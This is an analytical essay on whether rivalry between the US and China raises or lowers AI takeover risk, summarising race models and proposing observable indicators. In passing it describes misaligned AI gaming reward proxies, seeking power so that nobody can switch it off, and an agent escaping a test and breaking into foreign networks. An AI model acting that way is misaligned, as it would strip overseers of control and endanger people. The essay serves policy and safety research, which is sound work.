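# Observable indicators of whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk of AI takeover

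## What the question asks and why the answer could go either way

Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI gains control over the world's main decisions and people cannot reverse it. Researchers disagree about whether competition between powerful states makes such an event more likely. Some argue that states that fear each other rush AI development, which leads developers to release systems they do not understand. Others argue that hostile states withhold computer chips from each other, threaten sabotage and watch their own laboratories more closely, so the technology arrives later or under tighter security. Both effects can occur at once, which makes it hard to judge whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk overall.

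Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace misalignment to how developers train AI. Developers reward a system for behaviour that looks right, but the reward is only a proxy for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Training also leaves the reasons for a system's behaviour largely unknown, so a system that behaved well in training may behave differently once people rely on it. A system could seek power without being hostile, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, and with nobody able to switch the system off. Rendall and colleagues think the danger is serious, but they don't treat takeover as inevitable.

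Many writers speak of "loss of control" instead of takeover. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses the phrase for systems that act with substantial autonomy towards objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. This covers much more than takeover. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and its developers catch it a week later, they lost control of it for that week, even if it did nothing irreversible.

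Rivalry is competition between states, or groups of states, for power and security, ranging from contests over technology to war. A bloc is a group of states aligned against another, and the main blocs are China and the United States with its allies. Commercial competition is competition between companies for customers and money, and it would continue even if all governments were on good terms. The net sign is plus if rivalry's overall effect is to raise the probability of AI takeover, and minus if it is to lower it.

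### The comparison

Rivalry can only raise or lower the risk relative to some other amount of rivalry. Write $T$ for takeover, $r_1$ for one level of rivalry, $r_0$ for a lower level, and $C$ for all the other causes of takeover that rivalry does not itself change. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = P(T \mid \text{rivalry set to } r_1,\ C) - P(T \mid \text{rivalry set to } r_0,\ C)$$

and the net sign is the sign of $\Delta$.

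$C$ should include how hard it is to align an AI system, because that difficulty is the same whatever the relations between Washington and Beijing. It should not include the time that laboratories spend on testing or the supply of chips. Rivalry works partly by changing those things, so holding them fixed would remove part of the effect we want to measure.

A world in which the blocs hold regular safety talks and have fewer trade restrictions is a more useful low-rivalry comparison for today's relations than world peace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus its opponent's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". At zero, the state ignores its opponent's capability, and as the coefficient grows, the opponent's gains reduce the state's security more. The coefficient defines a scale for rivalry but doesn't measure where any real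 government sits on it. The effect of rivalry on takeover risk could also change direction along that scale, since a little rivalry might hurry everyone while a great deal might wreck the supply chain.

The answer also depends on the time period. Anything that delays powerful AI almost automatically lowers the chance of takeover by a given date, such as 2035. But a delay lowers the chance of takeover ever happening only if people use the extra years to make AI safer or to decide not to build the most dangerous systems.

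Danger from AI can itself change relations between states, so a simple comparison of tense and calm years won't show whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk of takeover. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Two years later, officials told the newspaper that the two governments were quietly exploring an emergency channel for AI because Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed them both. Someone looking only at the dates would see talks resume just as AI became more dangerous, and might conclude that the talks had increased the danger.

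### The channels

A channel is one causal route from rivalry to takeover risk. Four channels would raise the risk:

- Less testing. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time for work on alignment and divert money and attention from safety research.
- Faster delegation, meaning that people give AI systems decisions or actions they used to make or approve themselves. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a threatened government may grant an AI system sensitive data, the power to issue commands and freedom from human approval, all of which would help a misaligned system.
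- Less shared safety knowledge. Rivals keep secrets, so a laboratory in one bloc may never learn of a failure, or a remedy, that a laboratory in the other has already found.
- Incidents mistaken for attacks. An AI agent that escapes its developers and breaks into a foreign network can look like a weapon of the state it came from, and two governments busy retaliating against each other are poorly placed to hunt it down together.

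Four others would lower it:

- Delay. Rivals stop trading components and ideas, and in a war they may destroy factories and data centres, so everyone's progress slows.
- Sabotage threats. A state that expects its rival to wreck any dash for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all thinking tasks) may decide not to try, which is the argument of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*.
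- Export controls. Washington has sought to delay China's AI, and an analysis in Lawfare warns that Beijing could look for ways to slow American progress in return.
- Closer state scrutiny. A government that regards AI as a strategic asset has reason to guard it, inspect it and limit who may use it.

Some of these routes can both raise and lower the risk. Export controls may slow the weaker side and also convince it that it has no time for testing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes opposing effects on scrutiny: geopolitical competition brings tighter state controls over the most advanced models, but the mistrust that comes with it blocks credible verification between the rivals.

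Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay discussed on the forum LessWrong, argues that international hostility would encourage governments to skimp on safety and to treat AI as a weapon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had also argued that competing teams would not share insights about how to control AI. The essay accepts this but points out that such teams would not share insights about making AI more capable either, so secrecy would reduce both safety and speed. The author wrote that the net effect "isn't clear to me". This is still a good reason to doubt any argument that counts the safety research lost to secrecy but leaves out the lost capabilities research.

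Eight years later, Stein-Perlman (2021), in *Great Power Conflict*, listed ways in which such conflict could matter for the long-term future. One item combined the time until superintelligence with the environment in which people achieve it, and he said he was very uncertain about the effects. He has since said he no longer endorses the post. Time and environment are still worth considering separately, because a war could postpone superintelligence by ten years but leave frightened, secretive governments to build it.

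Evidence for a single channel, however strong, can't settle whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk of AI takeover overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 10% at the lower level of rivalry, and that higher rivalry adds 4 percentage points through haste, secrecy and other channels but removes 5 through delay and scrutiny. The risk then falls to 9%, even if someone has proved that rivalry shortens testing. If delay and scrutiny removed only 3 points, the risk would rise to 11%.

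### Rivalry, commerce and war

People often run together three things that could each have a different effect: rivalry between states, competition between companies, and open war.

Companies would hurry even without rivalry between states. A laboratory might skip a week of tests, for example, because a competitor is about to release a model. A government can hold every company in its territory to the same rule, so that none loses customers by obeying, but Rendall and colleagues note that such regulation is much harder to achieve beyond a single state's borders. The essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that a race between governments could easily be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, because the developers might be unable to coordinate and governments that recognise the problem could impose moratoria on private work. On that view, rivalry between states could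 reduce the danger from commercial competition by bringing governments in.

But rivalry also gives governments a reason not to regulate AI companies. Rendall and colleagues observe that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. They also report the view of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, that American actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a US–China race to superintelligence, with much of the lobbying coming from the technology industry. If he is right, some of what looks like rivalry between states is commercial interest. The American government has also repeatedly loosened export controls on powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, which doesn't fit a simple race. Talk of a race is therefore a poor measure of how much rivalry there is.

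War is the most extreme form of rivalry, but most rivalry is not war. Kempkey and colleagues cite research finding that about 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of international conflict. They also point out that the Cold War produced dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the superpowers. Rivalry thus makes war more likely but not certain, so a full assessment of whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk of AI takeover has to include the effects of war, weighted by the probability that rivalry causes one.

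Taiwan shows how different kinds of rivalry could have opposite effects on takeover risk, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If American companies compete for customers while the chips arrive as usual, they cut testing short and the risk goes up, but Washington could correct this with a common rule. If Washington and Beijing come to see AI as a contest for supremacy while the chips still arrive, the haste is the same or worse and nobody can impose a rule on both, so the risk again goes up. But according to the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a war that destroyed the chip plants would almost certainly slow AI progress. The post cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's dominant chipmaker, and a much bleaker prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of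 the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. If the bleaker prediction is anywhere near right, war could lower the risk of takeover while rivalry short of war raises it.

The same post, whose author calls it mostly speculation, also raises the possibility that leaders realise during the fighting how important AI is. They would then start secret crash programmes with little room for safety research, although mutual sabotage might still delay everything. *An invasion of Taiwan is uncomfortably likely*, another forum post, assumes that the end of cooperation on issues such as AI would account for 40% of the catastrophic risk from an invasion. That figure covers only lost cooperation, which raises the risk. Lost chips lower it, and neither post measures which effect is larger.

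Wars elsewhere may disrupt computing much less. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) rejects the view that the strikes ended the Gulf's AI ambitions. That seems plausible, because a company can rebuild a data centre with chips from somewhere else, which it could not do if the plants that make the chips were gone.

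Kempkey and colleagues, who study wars other than those between great powers, expect such wars to encourage hasty deployment and make a misbehaving system harder to notice and stop. But they also say commanders may grow more cautious about unpredictable systems when a failure could lose a battle, and they aren't sure that war adds any pressure beyond what competition over AI would create. They call this the most speculative part of their work.

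### Who has argued each side, and what depends on it

Rendall and colleagues make a full case that rivalry raises the risk of AI takeover. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the premise usually used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers and the risk of losing control of the superintelligence. Formal models of races, in which each side trades safety for speed, mostly support this view as well.

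Fewer people argue outright that rivalry lowers the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged the United States to compete fiercely, argued that a healthy lead would let it use some of that lead for alignment work. This is advice for a state already in a rivalry. It doesn't show that rivalry makes anyone safer, since a state with no rival could take as long as it wanted. The argument that the threat of sabotage lowers the risk has a similar gap, because rivalry helps to motivate the dash for superintelligence that the threat restrains. Hendrycks and colleagues warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The better argument is that rivalry slows AI development in ways that a friendlier world would not, since chips and ideas would move freely there and companies would still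 compete.

Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays by writers who disagree about a related question, whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the ambiguous period before AI matches people across most tasks. They focus mainly on war and stability between states. Their answers don't directly apply to takeover, because a development that makes war less likely could still make takeover more likely.

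Whether rivalry raises or lowers takeover risk on balance matters because governments can change how much rivalry there is. If rivalry raises the risk, easing tension between the blocs reduces it, in addition to any effect on peace. If rivalry lowers the risk, easing tension removes delays and controls that were holding the risk down, and someone who cares about takeover would have to weigh that loss against the other large benefits of good relations. A mistake in either direction could be very harmful, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that the uncertainty may not be resolved until it is too late to act.

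Some measures are worth taking whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk of takeover, because they change one way rivalry affects that risk and leave the rest of the rivalry alone. After their summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to deal with notification, not technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. In November, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A hotline makes it less likely that someone mistakes an accident for an attack, without lifting any export controls. A broad settlement that reopened the trade in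 advanced chips could make takeover more or less likely, depending on whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk overall.

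## What models of races predict

Economists and political scientists often study races for dangerous technology as games, with a few players, a set of choices for each and a payoff for every outcome. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In each game, the effect of rivalry depends on specific conditions, such as how close the rivals are or whether they can see each other's progress, and researchers can observe some of these conditions. The games don't measure anything in the world, and the "disaster" in most of them is broader than AI takeover.

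In most of the models, someone always builds the technology, and the supply of chips continues however hostile the players become. So when a model predicts that rivalry is dangerous, this is partly because it leaves out delay, sabotage and export controls.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; journal publication 2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. A team's capability is how fast it could work without any precautions, given its money and talent. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

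In the model, the probability that the world avoids disaster equals the winner's safety. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as disaster.

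Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Let $d$ be the leader's advantage in capability and $s$ the safety it chooses. The trailing team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s-d$, and a victory at that level would be worth about $s-d$ to it. Staying behind is worth $(1-e)s$. The trailing team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

$$s-d \le (1-e)s, \quad\text{which means}\quad s \le \frac{d}{e}.$$

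The leader picks the most safety that this allows. The probability of disaster is then $1-d/e$, where $d$ is the lead and $e$ is the enmity, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

In an invented example, the leader's capability is 0.7, the other team's is 0.5, and enmity is 0.4. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by enmity, 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.36 if it lost, so it would prefer to win. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25 and the probability of disaster rises to 75%. If enmity drops to 0.2, the leader chooses full safety and there is no disaster.

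Bova and colleagues also give a formula for the average risk when nobody knows in advance which team will be more capable. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average risk with two teams is $e-e^2/3$, which is 35% at an enmity of 0.4 and 59% at 0.8. With five teams and an enmity of 0.4, the risk is 60%, because a close second is more likely when there are more teams.

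Enmity can't lower the risk in this model, since it never delays anything, and it has no effect when the leader is far enough ahead. So the model would gain support if leading laboratories shortened their tests as a hostile rival approached and lengthened them again when the lead grew. It would lose support if laboratories kept testing as thoroughly as before, even with hostile rivals close behind.

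Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, a promise by each developer to give away part of any enormous profit. In their version, the promise has the same effect as reducing enmity, because losers are better off when the winner shares. If the winner gave half its prize to causes that every team valued as much as its own victory, enmity would fall by half. In the example above, enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the risk from 75% to 50%. They also find that developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

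### What rivals learn about each other

More knowledge makes the race worse in *Racing to the precipice*, because teams that know they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this holds only for some races. Their players are two states competing to build a powerful military technology. Each again trades safety for performance, and enmity again measures the cost of losing. But the better performer no longer wins for certain. If the states' performances are $k_1$ and $k_2$, state 1 wins with probability

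$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}},$$

where $e$ is now the ordinary mathematical constant and $m$ is decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead helps. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when $m$ is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. When decisiveness is close to zero, luck settles the race and neither state gains anything by cutting safety. As it rises, risk nearly always rises too.

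Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare secret capabilities with public ones. In a secret race, a state that knows it is weak suspects it is behind and takes risks to catch up. When capabilities are public, rivals who are far apart can relax, but rivals who are close can see that sacrificing a little safety could win the race. In the example they plot, which assumes high enmity, secrecy is more dangerous than openness until decisiveness reaches about 6, after which openness is more dangerous. The risk is never higher when states know no one's capability, including their own, than when each state knows only its own.

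The same paper illustrates this with four historical cases:

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | 1950s missile race: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is the most instructive case. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they didn't have, hoping the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. This fits the model's account of a state that races because it wrongly thinks it is behind. It is less informative about safety, since the main evidence is how many missiles each side built, not how carefully it tested them. South Africa is a weak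 case for another reason, because it wasn't in a close race with anyone.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), study how the size of the gap between rivals affects risk in a race that unfolds over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, they find that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This contradicts the simpler model, in which a wider lead always helps. One possible explanation is that a state which regards defeat as nearly as bad as disaster will gamble more as its position gets worse. Export controls, which aim to widen the gap, could therefore make a moderately hostile rival give up the race but make a very hostile one abandon its precautions.

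One indicator is whether the trailing bloc's laboratories cut tests when the bloc falls further behind. If they do, the high-hostility case looks closer to the truth, and if they keep testing or test more, the moderate-hostility case does. The effect of information is easiest to observe after a surprise, such as the release of a model that reveals a rival to be much closer than anyone thought. Shorter tests afterwards would suggest a decisive race, while unchanged tests would suggest that developers doubt a small lead is worth much.

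Some evidence supports that doubt. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety research, contrary to the older model. But the companies were then at a fairly early stage, when a lead of a few months mattered little. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a small lead could matter far more, and the laboratories' early behavior would be a poor guide to their later behavior.

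Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A laboratory in second place may lose control of a system too. This gives weaker states more reason to be careful, since their choices matter even if they lose. But each state also gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. In the model this second effect is stronger, so the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows.

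### Whether danger slows a race

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Meanwhile safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the most capable AI stays within what safety knowledge covers. Beyond that line, disaster can strike at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Write $\lambda$ for the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes once firms race past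 the safe line. (When the hazard changes along the way, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an equivalent constant.) There are three cases:

- If $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the safe line can't sustain a slower pace.
- If $\lambda$ lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, the firms may race or they may pace themselves, and either is an equilibrium.
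- If $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In one of their examples, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and $g$ is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The equivalent hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so the firms could either race or slow down. A leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races as well. This small difference makes racing rational against a rival that won't stop, even though both firms would do better if both slowed down.

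More danger, faster safety research and greater patience therefore all favour restraint. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety when the race begins, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

The boundaries also imply that rivalry could lower the risk even if no one destroys chip plants or sabotages a rival. The number $\beta$ measures how much one side's progress hurts the other, which is close to what rivalry means. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.7 and the other numbers stay the same. When $\beta$ is 0.2, the lower boundary is 0.9 and the firms race. Raising $\beta$ to 1 lowers that boundary to 0.5, so they could pace themselves. This happens because when two strong rivals advance together, each one's progress cancels much of the other's gain, so they give up less by slowing down together.

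A larger $\beta$ makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium too. If the danger builds up gradually past the safe line instead of appearing all at once, a larger $\beta$ also makes an endless race easier to sustain. It shrinks the profits that a later disaster would wipe out, so the firms worry less about disaster.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can work in private before its rival notices, it can build a lead that it keeps even after the rival starts racing again. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the numbers above, pacing can survive a detection delay about seven times as long at a constant hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. At a hazard of 1 or more, it survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the laboratories could shorten the delay.

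This seems to conflict with the finding that openness can make a close race worse, but Emery-Xu and colleagues let each state choose its level of safety only once. A state that learns its rival is close can reduce its safety, but it can't offer to slow down if the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other throughout the race, so seeing a rival's progress lets them enforce a truce. Openness is therefore more likely to calm a race if the rivals can still change course after learning about each other.

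#### When a shared catastrophe fails to deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that danger does nothing to restrain a race that is already under way. His players are two states, and the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work) dominates the other. Let $V$ be the value of the technology, $p$ the probability that it is safe, $D$ the cost of catastrophe to each state, and $I$ the cost of deploying. If the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are

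$$\text{leader: } pV-(1-p)D-I \qquad\qquad \text{follower: } -(1-p)D.$$

The harm from a catastrophe counts equally against leading and following, because a state that holds back suffers just as much from its rival's mistake. The two terms therefore cancel, and the state prefers to lead whenever $V$ is greater than $I/p$, however large the catastrophe would be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ is 0.8, $I$ is 10, $D$ is 100 and $V$ is 30. Leading is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and following is worth −20, so each state would rather lead even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of $V$ where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5, above which leading is better than following, to 37.5, above which leading has a positive expected value. If a worse catastrophe raises $D$ to 1,000, the upper end rises to 262.5 but the lower end stays at 12.5, so states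 deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of $V$ and none are deterred.

The weakness of the comparison is that it leaves out the case where neither state deploys. Both then get zero, which is better than −6 or −20. Tan's states can't count on this because he assumes that the opponent is already accelerating. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Koh's result likewise depends on a rival who might slow down. So the conclusions about danger differ depending on whether each side believes that the other would stop if it did.

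Danger can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. With the same numbers, suppose a state believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. By its own estimate, deploying first avoids an expected loss of 10, which equals the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the technology were worth almost nothing. This "saviour premium" grows as the state's fear of catastrophe increases. If both states reason this way, at least one is wrong about being safer.

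Tan points out that China and the United States accelerated in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were warning most loudly about misalignment. This is weak support for his model, because it also fits two of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, one in which the danger is too low to stop a race and one in which the firms could have slowed down but didn't. A serious accident short of catastrophe would be a better test. Tan expects such "warning shots" to fail to slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. If one bloc slowed down after an accident and the other followed, that would count strongly against his model. If both carried on, or if officials used the accident to argue that the careless side must not win, that would support it.

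Tan finds that inspection has mixed effects. Reliable monitoring calms the leader while its rival is years away, but near the end of the race it shows the trailing state that it is about to lose everything, and that state may panic and deploy an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would delay deployment until deploying benefited the two states overall.

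### Three laboratories and a slower takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates dates and probabilities for a race between three companies in one country. The race covers takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, but arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

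Going slower has a benefit and a cost. Researchers learn more about safety before each new level of capability, but the world spends longer exposed to dangerous systems. Gan calls the overall reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". A racing company accepts that month only if its value is at least

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\pi$ the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, and $\kappa$ how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. In Gan's example this comes to 8.3% a month. A common rule for all three would accept a month of delay for just 0.25%. Under a common rule nobody loses ground by waiting, and the companies together count the whole hazard instead of a third each.

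Gan is explicit that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, and it matters which of them he put in by hand:

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff when companies race | 18 months | Assumed, from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Catastrophe when they race | 75% | Assumed, from the same example |
| Catastrophe under strict safety assessment | 40% | Assumed, from the same example |
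| Computing power spent on capability in the race | 50% | Imposed |
| Prize's share of the total at stake | 50% | Assumed |
| Effect of a head start ($\kappa$) | 0.075 a month | Fitted so that racing companies choose 50% |
| Takeoff under a common rule | 69 months | Calculated |
| Catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | Calculated |

The model assumes that a race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk, and calculates what a common rule would achieve if those things were true. The rule that produces 69 months is extreme, because it nearly stops capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could delay takeoff by no more than a year, the risk would fall only to 47%. If the initial risk were 25% instead of 75%, the unrestricted common rule would lower it to 3.8%.

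More companies make the race shorter and riskier. Two racing companies take almost 28 months and run a 53% risk, while four take under 15 months and run an 81% risk. Restraint by one company lowers the risk much less than a rule that binds them all. If one of the three slows almost to a stop, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. The White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race in this model, because it sets no limit on speed.

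The result reverses if safety researchers learn nothing from the extra time, because delay then only prolongs the danger and a faster takeoff is safer. This reversal depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when takeoff does, which is doubtful if the resulting AI is misaligned. Still, the model confirms that the benefit of slowing down depends on how people use the time.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they published every capability finding immediately, since none could get ahead. This can't settle whether secrecy helps or harms, because Gan assumes that shared research moves only as fast as one company making the average effort. Companies that pool their discoveries would probably move faster.

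The most useful indicator would be the share of computing power that companies devote to capability research. Gan's model would gain support if that share rose when a new competitor reached the frontier and fell when one dropped out. It would lose support if the share stayed the same, or if one company's pause led its competitors to pause fully.

### From companies to states

These authors mean different things by competition, and only some of them mean rivalry between states. The closest parameters to that are enmity and Fudenberg and Koh's $\beta$, which plays the same role as the "rivalry coefficient" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The number of racers and the size of the prize are poor substitutes. The number of racers can stay the same when relations between governments improve, and export controls might even reduce it. The size of the prize depends partly on the technology, while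 rivalry affects how much a government fears that the other side will win the prize.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but states differ from companies in several ways. The firms in their model consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted the harm to society. A government has more reason than a company to count that harm, so states should be more careful in this respect. But a government may also see defeat as almost as bad as disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, raising such enmity from 0.4 to 1 increases the average risk of disaster with two teams from 35% to 67%.

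States would also have to agree on Gan's common rule and check compliance themselves, and admitting a rival government's inspectors to a laboratory is much harder than admitting an independent evaluator. However, none of the models described here lets states cut off chips or threaten sabotage, and adding those options might well reverse the predicted net effect of rivalry on risk.

Evidence can therefore fit a race model without showing an effect of rivalry. If a laboratory cuts its tests whenever any competitor gets close, commercial competition explains the cuts. An effect of rivalry would have to appear as a difference, such as deeper cuts when the competitor belongs to the other bloc, or cuts that follow a diplomatic crisis while the market stays the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own, and advise testing the assumptions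 against real races.

| Model | Rivalry raises the risk if | Rivalry has no effect, or lowers the risk, if | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Enmity is greater than the leader's advantage | The leader is far enough ahead (no effect) | Leaders shorten tests as a hostile rival gets close |
| Stafford, Trager and Dafoe | Hostility is high and one side is far behind | Hostility is low, so a wide gap calms the race | Whether the trailing bloc cuts tests as it falls further behind |
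| Emery-Xu and colleagues | A small lead is likely to decide the race | Luck decides it (no effect) | Changes in testing after a surprise reveals how close the rivals are |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Danger builds gradually, so an endless race is easier to sustain | Danger is immediate and rivals can see each other, so both may slow (lowers) | One side slows and the other follows once it can check |
| Tan | The loser gets almost nothing and each side expects the other to deploy | The two sides share the prize equally (no effect) | No slowdown after a serious accident, and appeals to the rival's poor safety as a reason to hurry |
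| Gan | It sharpens the contest, and delay would have improved safety | Extra time teaches nothing about safety, so haste shortens the danger (lowers) | The share of computing power spent on capability when a competitor arrives or leaves |

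## How to choose, weigh and combine indicators

An indicator is something observable that is more likely under one answer than under the other. It might be more likely if rivalry raises the risk of AI takeover than if rivalry lowers it, or the reverse. Using indicators takes six steps:

1. Name the channel, so that it is clear how the thing observed could affect takeover risk.
2. Write down what each answer predicts.
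3. Find a comparison in which rivalry varies and as little else as possible does.
4. Check for confounders. A confounder is a third factor that changes both rivalry and the indicator, and so imitates an effect.
5. Assign a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if rivalry raises the risk, divided by its probability if rivalry lowers it.
6. Combine the ratios of all the indicators, allowing for any overlap between them.

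### What indicators measure

Rivalry affects takeover risk in two stages. It changes something, such as the length of safety tests, and that change then makes takeover more or less likely. If the channels work separately, the net effect is roughly

$$\Delta \approx \sum_i a_i b_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the change in channel $i$ per unit of rivalry, and $b_i$ is the change in takeover risk per unit of that channel. One unit of rivalry can be the whole step from the lower level to the higher one.

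Suppose, with invented numbers, that more rivalry shortens testing by 10 days and that each lost day adds 0.1 percentage points to takeover risk. The shorter testing then adds 1.0 point. Suppose also that rivalry delays powerful AI by 3 months and that each month of delay removes 0.5 points. The delay then removes 1.5 points, so rivalry lowers the risk by 0.5 points overall. But if each lost day of testing adds more than 0.15 points, rivalry raises the risk. At 0.2 points a day, for example, the shorter testing adds 2.0 points, and rivalry raises the risk by 0.5 points overall.

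In both cases, tests are 10 days shorter and AI arrives 3 months later, so even perfect measurements of both figures wouldn't show whether rivalry raised or lowered the risk. Indicators measure only $a_i$, how much rivalry changes each channel. Nobody can directly measure $b_i$, how much the channel changes the risk, because no AI takeover has ever happened.

Economists sometimes estimate the two stages from separate data. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes a method that combines an experiment measuring a treatment's effect on an intermediate result with other data relating that result to the final outcome. The second set of data doesn't exist for takeover, so estimates of $b_i$ have to come from theory, expert judgement or the study of smaller accidents. Kempkey and colleagues avoid putting numbers on how conflict affects loss of control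 because they think the numbers would be falsely precise. They instead ask whether each route is plausible, whether it adds anything new and how bad the result would be.

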